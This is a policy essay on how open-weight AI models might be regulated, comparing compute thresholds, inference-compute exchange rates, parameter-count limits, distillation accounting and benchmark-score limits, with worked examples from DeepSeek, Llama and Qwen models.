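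In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute typically reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and programming, they think using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These effects are larger than Heim and Koessler expected in 2024, when they thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute.

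A model's recorded training compute stays the same when users get better results from it after release. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and uses two operations per parameter, so it needs about 10^11 FLOP for each token, leaving out attention. A thousand attempts at a problem, each 1,000 tokens long, take about 10^17 FLOP, or about a hundred-millionth of the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP recorded for its training. Someone who downloads the weights can make those attempts and later switch to better software for choosing among them. The system then solves problems that it couldn't solve on the day of release.

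There are limits to what extra inference compute can do. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because returns level off until researchers find new ways to use it. Making many attempts helps most when someone can tell which one succeeded, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but much harder for a laboratory procedure.

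*Beyond Training*, a survey from September 2026, compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none of them bases any duty on inference compute.

Simply adding inference operations to training operations would achieve nothing, since 10^17 disappears next to 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos instead recommend that governments take inference into account through exchange rates in powers of ten, which amounts to adding logarithms:

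log10(effective compute) = log10(training compute) + w × log10(inference multiple).

The inference multiple is the compute a model uses on an answer divided by the usual amount, and w is the exchange rate between inference and training compute. If a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 100, w is 2/3. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the usual level then has an effective compute of 10^(24 + 2), or 10^26 FLOP.

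The multiple is hard to choose because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes, such a threshold depends on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The developer of a hosted model can cap what each customer spends, but nobody can do so after an open-weight release, so a regulator would have to guess how much a determined attacker could afford. The same essay suggests the simpler rule of keeping 10^26 FLOP as the general threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Since leading developers now routinely train for reasoning, the lower number would in practice become the main threshold, and both DeepSeek-V4 models would exceed it.

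### Keeping the number up to date

Governments can change a compute threshold after setting it. The 2023 US order called for regular updates. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but it contains no formula for doing so.

A schedule for lowering the limit would be difficult to write while the rate of progress is so uncertain. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2- to 50-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's range, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP should drop to between 2.5 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^21 FLOP after two years, a 625-fold spread. Regulators would do better to look at which models have recently reached the capability in question and how much compute they took. They would have to do this often, because at a tenfold gain a year even a new threshold is off by a factor of about three within six months.

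An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold that would not have needed updates. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The compute needed to qualify would have fallen as methods improved. Legislators replaced this test with a fixed number of operations and a minimum training cost, which are easier to check but go out of date.

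Another reply, favoured by Kumar and Manning and by Hooker, is a relative threshold, which rises with the largest training runs. For a known danger it should fall instead, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. If the largest runs keep growing about fourfold a year while the compute needed falls three- to tenfold, the ratio between the threshold and that compute grows by a factor of 12 to 40 every year.

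### New dangers and cheap ones

A high threshold will miss newer models that match older ones with less compute. The most serious defence of it, despite this gap, rests on the argument by Pilz and colleagues that developers with the most compute will usually be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Oversight of a few large companies would then give everyone else warning and some time to prepare.

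Pilz and colleagues note exceptions to this argument. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, and they expect smaller developers to catch up wherever extra compute stops bringing much improvement. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues more broadly that returns to compute are diminishing so much that modestly funded models will approach the best ones. The leaders' fast-growing budgets make it harder for others to catch up. So far the leaders have kept some advantage, though DeepSeek estimates it at only a matter of months.

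For open weights, the main problem with this argument is that it addresses where a danger first appears, while releasing weights affects how far it spreads. Suppose a company finds that its hosted model, trained with 10^26 FLOP, can carry out serious cyberattacks, and keeps the weights private. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, another developer can build an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP a year later, or with 10^24 FLOP after two years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers neither of these later models. If either developer publishes the weights, attackers who could never have afforded to train such a model can run it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 GPUs or more, while running it takes only a few.

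Once a company or government finds a dangerous ability in the largest models, regulators can estimate the least compute that would now reproduce it and set the threshold for reviewing open releases below that. This works only for a limited time, because the compute needed keeps falling. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^23 in three years if the requirement falls tenfold a year, or in under seven years if it halves every 8 months. By the earlier estimate of an A100 chip's weekly output, ten chips could supply 10^23 FLOP in about a year. A threshold low enough to cover the capability would by then apply to thousands of harmless projects.

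## Parameter count as a limit

Parameter count is one of the two quantities in the compute formula, and the easier one to check. Developers usually advertise it, sometimes in the model's name, as with Llama 3.1 405B, and finding it requires no testing. Once the weights are public, anyone can calculate it by multiplying the dimensions of each table of weights and adding up the results. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) does this calculation for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. A typical layer has about 11.5 billion parameters, and the whole model has 671 billion. Outsiders could spot a false parameter count on the day of release, whereas a developer might understate training compute without being caught.

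Outsiders cannot check the size of hosted models this way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates it from how many obscure facts the models can recall, and an early version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence re-analysed that version, changed the scoring, removed ambiguous questions and got about 1.5 trillion. A size limit therefore suits open releases better than hosted models, although outsiders can confirm the parameter count only after the weights are released, when it is too late to stop the release.

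### Size limits in American and European rules

The 2023 US executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" as having "at least tens of billions of parameters", so a smaller model was exempt however dangerous it was. A larger model qualified only if it was also trained on broad data, was useful in many contexts, and either performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health or could easily be modified to do so. Built-in safeguards did not exempt a model that met these conditions.

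The order asked NTIA, the telecommunications agency, to advise the president on open weights. NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), interpreted the order's vague phrase "tens of billions" as 10 billion or more parameters. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence could neither settle whether restrictions on open weights were warranted nor rule them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to restrict access if they grew. Among other things, it wanted to track how long a capability takes to spread from the leading closed models to open ones. In the meantime, developers could continue publishing weights. The size test lapsed when President Trump rescinded the order.

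NTIA acknowledged that many highly capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its report, and that better designs and training could let models below the limit match older ones above it. *Policy Approaches*, the report's chapter on possible rules, gives the most damaging example. People make AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images with open models "well below" 10 billion parameters. To illustrate these sizes, NTIA cites Stable Diffusion 3, a family of image generators with 800 million to 8 billion parameters. The limit therefore left out models used for abuse that was already happening in 2024, while the weapons and cyberattacks named in the order were largely fears about the future.

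Recital 98 of the EU's AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, gives a figure ten times lower. It says that "models with at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documenting the model and adopting a copyright policy.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) converted the billion parameters into a compute threshold, 10^23 FLOP, because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission based the threshold on eight models of roughly a billion parameters, which show that a larger model does not always take more compute to train. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, took the least compute, about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and is below the threshold. The smallest, with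 600 million, is above it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the combined effect of longer training, better data and better methods on what a model of a given size can do. They trained small reference models and fitted a curve relating size to performance on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For any other model, the curve gives an effective size, meaning the number of parameters a reference model would need to do equally well. They then define

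capability density = effective size / actual size.

A model with 7 billion parameters that performs like a 21-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral 7B, matched or beat it with 35% of the parameters. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version of the study published in November 2025 covers 51 models and reports a doubling time of 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025.

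At that rate, the size needed for a given performance falls tenfold in just under 12 months. A model with 10 billion parameters would match a 100-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

The true rate may well be slower. Xiao and colleagues note that the estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. The reference models they trained all have fewer than a billion parameters, so estimating the effective size of a large model means extrapolating far beyond them. Benjamin and Lawrence call the paper "very suspect" but haven't yet explained why. The method also assumes that reference models train on 1 trillion tokens, so a small model trained on 15 trillion can get a high density simply because its developer paid for a longer run. That would be a serious flaw in a measure of scientific progress, but it matters less here because a capable small model falls below a size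 limit whether its capability comes from better methods or longer training.

Some newer DeepSeek models perform about as well as larger, older ones, or better. Before the later stages of training, the 284-billion-parameter version of *DeepSeek-V4* beat its 671-billion-parameter predecessor, V3.2, on most benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. At the same stage of training, that model roughly matched the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and programming.

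The number of parameters needed to recall obscure facts hasn't fallen in the same way. Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing difficulty, ending with the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of rarely cited researchers. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Release date made no detectable difference, so a model from 2026 recalls about as much as one of the same size from 2023. This is probably because a model can't work out such facts by reasoning and has to store them. Earlier experiments suggest that it can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Benjamin and Lawrence judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong, but every check they made still showed no improvement over time among models of the same size.

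How well a model's size predicts its danger therefore depends on the type of harm. If making a biological weapon requires little-known technical details, a small model is at a disadvantage, though its user may be able to compensate with a search engine or a folder of papers. Finding flaws in software probably depends more on reasoning, where the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model does about as well as the larger one when given more thinking time. V4.1-Flash similarly matches leading closed models on standard tests of AI agents but trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

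### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models have more than one parameter count. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the weights are divided among 256 sub-networks called experts, plus one that every token passes through. A router, itself a small part of the model, picks a few of the 256 for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active ones and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The main training run therefore took about

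6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 has 67 times as many parameters as a 10-billion-parameter limit would allow, but its training used only a third of the compute allowed by a limit of 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters and took more than eleven times as much compute, yet DeepSeek-V3 was the stronger model. The size limit would have worked better in this case, because the compute limit would have missed the best open model of its day. But a 10-billion-parameter limit also covers many models that nobody worries about, so the fact that it covers DeepSeek-V3 is only weak evidence in its favor.

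A rule has to specify whether it counts total or active parameters. The US order referred to what a model "contains", which suggests the total. Counting active parameters would create odd results. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its model uses 8 billion parameters while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing an answer, so the model would be under a 10-billion limit during the first step and over it during the second. The total is also open to argument, because the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a memory module called Engram, from which it uses only a small part at a time.

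The total parameter count is still a better choice for a release rule than the active count. Anyone can check it from the files, and Li found that it accounts for 67% of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' factual recall, compared with 41% for the active count. The total also largely determines how much memory running the model takes. The active count mostly affects how much computation each token takes, and therefore speed and cost.

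### Who can run the model

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight to give bytes:

memory = N × bits / 8.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB when each parameter is stored in 16 bits, a common format. Quantization reduces this by rounding the weights so that each needs fewer bits. With 4 bits, a stored weight can take only 16 different values, and the same model fits into 35 GB. Anyone who has the weights can quantize them without new training data.

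| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 800 GB |

Real requirements are somewhat higher, because the computer also has to hold the text it is working on, and people often keep some weights at higher precision. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the 284-billion-parameter model on one server, whose four accelerator cards have about 550 GB of memory in total. The weights would not have fit at 16 bits, but they fit with the experts at 4 bits and most other weights at 8. The server produced about 89 tokens a second for one user and over 1,300 a second for 64 users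 at once. Rounding can make a model less accurate, but DeepSeek had trained this one to work with 4-bit experts.

An ordinary laptop can hold the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and a well-equipped workstation can hold the 70-billion-parameter one. The largest models need a server, which most people would have to rent, so the authorities could contact the server's provider. Legal takedown requests do little about a model that thousands of people run at home, but NTIA points out that they are more likely to work against large or heavily used models, because those are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

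If two models could do equal harm when misused, the smaller one is the riskier release because more people can run it. Suppose ten million people could run the small model, 50,000 could run the large one, and one in 100,000 of them would misuse it. The expected number of misusers would be 100 for the small model and 0.5 for the large one. A size limit set between the two would block the large model's release and allow the small one's.

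These numbers are invented, and the argument is based on who could run a model, not on counts of downloads or crimes. It is most convincing for abuse that many individuals commit with little money, such as making intimate images of people they know. It is weaker for attacks by criminal groups or governments, which can rent or buy servers. Larger models also still tend to be more capable than smaller ones built at about the same time with similar methods, so a size limit can identify the stronger models in that group. But a limit can block an old large model while allowing a new small one that is equally capable, and such matches become more common as capability per parameter rises.

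### Size as a floor

The best remaining use for parameter count is to exempt small models from all requirements. A student who publishes a model with 300 million parameters shouldn't have to pay for a biosecurity assessment. With a size threshold, the student knows before training starts that the model will be exempt, and anyone can confirm it afterwards.

Parameter count is less good at sparing small laboratories. A university group that trains a 12-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens uses about 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND formula, and its model is above a 10-billion-parameter floor. Meta's Llama 3 8B took a hundred times as much compute and is below that floor. Hobbyists who fine-tune a large open model have a similar problem, because their version has all the parameters of the original even if the extra training cost a few dollars.

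Compute follows a developer's budget more closely than parameter count does. The European Commission appears to have had small laboratories in mind when it chose 10^23 FLOP. Its consultation draft proposed a different value, based partly on models below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission dropped those examples because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so they didn't represent the models the law was meant to cover.

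A floor must also not exempt dangerous models, but a floor of 10 billion parameters does. It exempts the image generators in NTIA's example, and it would exempt any biological model as small as the open version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The general models it exempts also become more capable every year. If capability per parameter has doubled every seven months since NTIA's report in July 2024, which is only half as fast as the published estimate, a 10-billion-parameter model released in December 2026 would match a July 2024 model with roughly 180 billion.

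Exceptions could fix some of these problems. The Commission treats its compute figure as only indicative, so a model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, and a model above it doesn't count if all it can do well is transcribe speech. A size floor that exempts small models could likewise deny the exemption to image generators and models trained on biological data. A regulator can identify those without tests, from the type of model and its training data. Unusual skill at cyberattacks is harder to identify because someone has to test for it, and a floor is meant to spare small developers that testing. A floor of around a billion parameters with those two exceptions would still be useful to students and hobbyists who train their own small models. It would need regular review, and it would not help regulators decide which of the larger models are safe to publish.

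## Distillation: moving a strong model's abilities into a small one

Small models have improved partly because developers use larger ones to train them. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Compute limits are based on the number of operations used to train the student, and size limits on its number of parameters. Neither measure includes the teacher, so a model well below both limits can have abilities that the same amount of training compute would not have produced without the teacher.

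### What the teacher supplies

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In ordinary training, the only right answer is the token that actually follows in the text. If the text reads "she broke her arm", the model gets no credit for expecting "leg". A teacher might give "arm" 40%, "leg" 30% and "wrist" 10%, and the classic form of distillation trains the student to reproduce the whole list. The loss at each position is

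L = −Σ p(a) × log q(a),

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Each position now teaches the student that "leg" was nearly as good as "arm", which it would otherwise have to work out from many sentences. The developer needs the teacher's full probabilities, which in practice usually means having its weights, since hosted models tend to return only text.

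A cruder method needs only text. The teacher writes out answers, often with its reasoning, and the student trains on them like any other text. A company that hosts a model can hide the reasoning and show only the answers, but this may offer little protection. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a way to distill reasoning from two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, using only the solutions a user would see.

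A student trained this way sees only the teacher's work, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempt. The teacher then gives its own probabilities for each token of that attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches with the same loss, so the only difference is which model writes the training text. Alibaba trains its smaller vision models first on the teacher's answers and then on the student's own, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

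On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities, but for text the student wrote. A hosted teacher that withholds these probabilities could still grade the student's attempts or criticise them in words, but this feedback carries much less information.

Once a strong model's weights are published, anyone can use any form of distillation on it, and no provider can cut off a user who copies too much. The difficulty of running very large models is then less of a safeguard, because a model distilled from DeepSeek-V4-Pro can be small enough to run on a laptop.

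### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek released the first widely used open examples with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company assembled 804,745 samples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems and the rest tasks such as writing and translation. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It then fine-tuned six existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the full collection for two or three passes.

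The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right on the first try. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
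| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1 itself, 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student, a twentieth the size of its teacher, came within about seven points of it on AIME. It beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, on all three tests, though o1-mini had a higher competitive programming rating.

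DeepSeek also checked whether the 32B model could have learned to reason without a teacher. It gave the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with over five million attempts at problems in all. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one, and also scored lower on science and programming. The comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond today's best abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

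### Results with newer models

Alibaba got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter model in its Qwen3 family. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives its AIME 2024 score as 74.4% after on-policy distillation, which took 1,800 GPU hours, and 67.6% after reinforcement learning, which took 17,920. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the amount of feedback. Reinforcement learning gives the model a single score for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, while a teacher model gives feedback on each token.

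Researchers are still improving the method. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a new variant raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to above 41% within 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. On a set of logic puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter student outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher, while standard on-policy distillation collapsed partway through training and never caught up with the teacher.

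*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that the best way to set up the teacher depends on the task, its difficulty and what the student can follow. In its tests, the teacher's feedback helped most on the student's incorrect attempts.

Teachers in recent work can be hundreds of times larger than their students. *CoTranslator* (2026) trains students with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the main teacher and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as an alternative. Both teachers are open, so no company had to approve the distillation.

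### The compute account

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the cost of distillation into training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each token in a forward pass, their formula becomes

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T.

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. a and b are each 1 if the corresponding compute is counted and 0 if it isn't. Busbridge and colleagues use them to compare situations a developer might be in, such as already owning a teacher. A regulator writing a compute rule also has to decide which of this compute to count.

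DeepSeek trained R1's 32B student on 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each. That is 4.3 billion tokens in total, or 12.9 billion if DeepSeek trained on them three times. The formula's first term covers only this distillation step, so the student's original pretraining on 18 trillion tokens has to be added.

| Item | Calculation | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining the student | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
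| Training it on the teacher's answers | 6 × 32 billion × 12.9 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Writing the answers that DeepSeek kept | 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion | 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Pretraining the teacher | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The distillation step took less than a thousandth of the compute of either model's pretraining. The third row is too low because it leaves out attention and the wrong answers that DeepSeek threw away. But DeepSeek reports that it used only 5,000 GPU hours to create the data. Even if the chips had run the whole time at roughly their rated speed of 10^15 operations a second, creating the data would have taken 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or half a percent of the student's pretraining compute.

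Producing a strong model through distillation still takes substantial compute. The student had already used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP before DeepSeek trained it, slightly more than its teacher's pretraining, and all of that counts toward a compute limit. The limit excludes the teacher's pretraining and reinforcement learning, which made its answers worth copying. Distillation can therefore greatly improve the student's reasoning while barely raising its recorded compute.

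A team that downloads a pretrained student pays only for the last stage of training, which costs under $2,000 at Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. Such a team might not think of itself as an AI developer, let alone one near a legal threshold.

### How much gets through

Busbridge and colleagues studied how good a student can become by training students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The student's final loss depended on its own size, the amount of distillation data and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only by changing the teacher's loss. A formula based on these relationships predicted the students' losses to within about 1%. The students were trained with the probability-matching loss from the start, so the results apply less directly to fine-tuning a finished model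 on a teacher's answers.

A better teacher helped the student only up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher made the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a weak student to imitate. A 4-billion-parameter student won't necessarily gain more from Kimi K3 than from a smaller model, and the teacher's training compute is a poor guide to how much of its ability the student received.

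Ordinary training also did at least as well as distillation when the student had enough data and compute. A developer that had to train a teacher for only one student would have done better to use all the compute on the student. Distillation saves compute when the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes too. Open-weight releases meet the first condition by giving everyone a teacher that someone else has already trained.

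Distillation transfers some kinds of ability more easily than others. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with artificial facts and an artificial skill. The facts were random tables of digits that a model could only memorise, and the skill was combining several lookups in the right order when a calculation had separate branches. They gave some teachers extra facts and others extra skill, then distilled each into a student that lacked both. Averaged over four base models, students of the skilled teachers solved 79% of problems with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with under 1% for a control group. Students of the teachers with extra facts answered only 13% of simple questions about those facts.

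The loss function caused the poor factual transfer. On-policy distillation commonly uses reverse KL, which penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. A student that gives the right fact almost no probability is therefore penalised little for missing it. Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, which penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely, and this restored much of the factual transfer. Forward KL amounts to the probability-matching loss given earlier, and training on a teacher's written answers approximates it.

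The students distilled from R1 show how a narrow gain can look like a broad one. The smallest scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics contest, a result DeepSeek's paper emphasizes. But it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on the science questions, and 16.9% against GPT-4o's 32.9% on a programming test. Mathematics and programming made up three quarters of the training samples, so it isn't surprising that contest mathematics improved most.

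### Do dangerous abilities transfer too?

All these experiments measure performance on tasks such as mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and recall. They don't directly show whether a student model picks up its teacher's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so any answer has to be extrapolated.

The extrapolation seems safest for cyberattacks, because finding software flaws draws on programming and multi-step reasoning, which both transfer well. The 32B model distilled from R1 scored 57.2% on the programming test, compared with R1's 65.9%. However, the test's contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike an attack on a real network.

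There are more reasons to doubt that distillation can transfer abilities related to biological weapons. Li found that small models have limited room for little-known facts, though a student may still have enough for one specialised field. DeepSeek could discard wrong solutions because mathematical answers are easy to check, whereas checking advice about laboratory work may take an experiment.

A hosted teacher's refusals may keep some dangerous material out of its answers, but they don't stop a student from learning a general skill, such as programming, from harmless examples and applying it elsewhere. The student also doesn't necessarily inherit the teacher's safety training. DeepSeek took the reasoning samples for its students from a version of R1 that had not yet had harmlessness training, and it gave the students no reinforcement learning. Any tendency to refuse had to come from the original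 Qwen or Llama model or from the other samples.

Based on this evidence, I think regulators should, as a rule of thumb, assume that dangerous abilities that depend heavily on reasoning transfer to the small model until tests show otherwise. They should treat transfer as uncertain for those that depend heavily on knowledge.

### Counting the teacher in law

New York came closest to writing distillation into a compute threshold. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law, which has no distillation clause.

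The New York clause formally covered students trained on a rival's hosted model, because its definition of distillation included training on a larger model's outputs. But the student's developer would have had to know whether the rival had used more than 10^26 operations and spent more than $100 million, which companies rarely disclose. The $5 million minimum would have excluded most small students anyway. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what R1's 32B student used, including its pretraining.

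The EU counts some of the teacher's work toward the student's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes "synthetic data generation" in a model's cumulative training compute, and the European Commission's guidelines follow it. In the formula, this sets a to 1 and leaves b at 0. A developer using a rival's hosted model could only guess how many operations each answer took, but the error would hardly matter. For R1's student, generating the data accounts for at most half a percent of the total.

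California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have applied to derivatives of covered models, but it defined derivatives as copies, modified or unmodified. Pistillo and Villalobos think this could have included some distilled models. The definition fits poorly when a developer distills a rival's hosted model, because the developer never has a copy of that model.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. One is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the teacher was only used inside the company that built it. This would stop a developer from keeping a large model internal and publishing a small one that learned from it. It would not have covered R1's students under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since pretraining R1's base model took only a third of that. This remedy also has the same problem as the New York clause when the teacher is a rival's hosted model.

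Their other remedy avoids that problem by lowering the threshold tenfold for any distilled model, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. A regulator would need to know that distillation took place but not how large the teacher was. The new threshold would cover R1's students of 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters but not the three smaller ones. The factor of ten is a rough guess. The examples behind it range from a 2.5-fold to a 50-fold saving, and some compare model size rather than compute. The rule would also need a minimum amount of distillation. Otherwise, training on a few hundred chatbot answers would be enough to move a model into the stricter category.

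A simpler idea is to set b to 1 and add the teacher's training compute to the student's. For R1's 32B student, the two pretraining runs come to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's later training took 147,000 GPU hours, at most about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the same nominal speed, so the total stays below 10^25. Now take an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its teacher:

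1.7 × 10^24 + 9.7 × 10^24 = 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP.

If V4-Pro's training compute were added to its student's, the student would cross the EU's threshold even if it had learned only school mathematics. The same 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be added for every other student of V4-Pro, however little it had learned. This method ignores the capacity gap and would treat hobby projects as models with presumed systemic risk.

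All the rules that depend on identifying the teacher also depend on the student's developer being honest, and a developer that copied a rival's model against its terms of service has a strong incentive to hide it. American laboratories now treat such copying as a security threat. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) reports that they have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so they can work together against Chinese theft and distillation of their models. Sharing evidence of suspicious use might help them identify some students' teachers. The institute adds that fear of distillation is one reason the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models. It proposes granting the antitrust protection only to companies that commit to regular open-weight releases, each after an independent risk evaluation.

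A regulator who tests a distilled model directly doesn't need to know which model it was distilled from. The choice of test matters a great deal, however, because the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would rank far above GPT-4o if the test covered only contest mathematics.

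## General benchmark scores as a limit

A limit on general benchmark scores covers a capable model however its developer built it. For example, a rule could require a review before a developer publishes the weights of any model that scores above a set level. The rule would apply whether the score came from a huge training run, better data or a teacher model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rank well above Llama 3.1 405B, despite its smaller training run. A regulator can keep the same score limit over time, instead of repeatedly lowering a compute limit to cover the same ability.

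Nobody knows a model's benchmark score before training, but that matters less for open weights, since the developer decides whether to publish them after training. The EU's AI Act already lists benchmark results among the criteria the Commission may consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. The harder problems are whether a general score is a good indication of how dangerous a model is, and whether anyone can measure it reliably enough for a rule.

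### Combining benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark separates models only within a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

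expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

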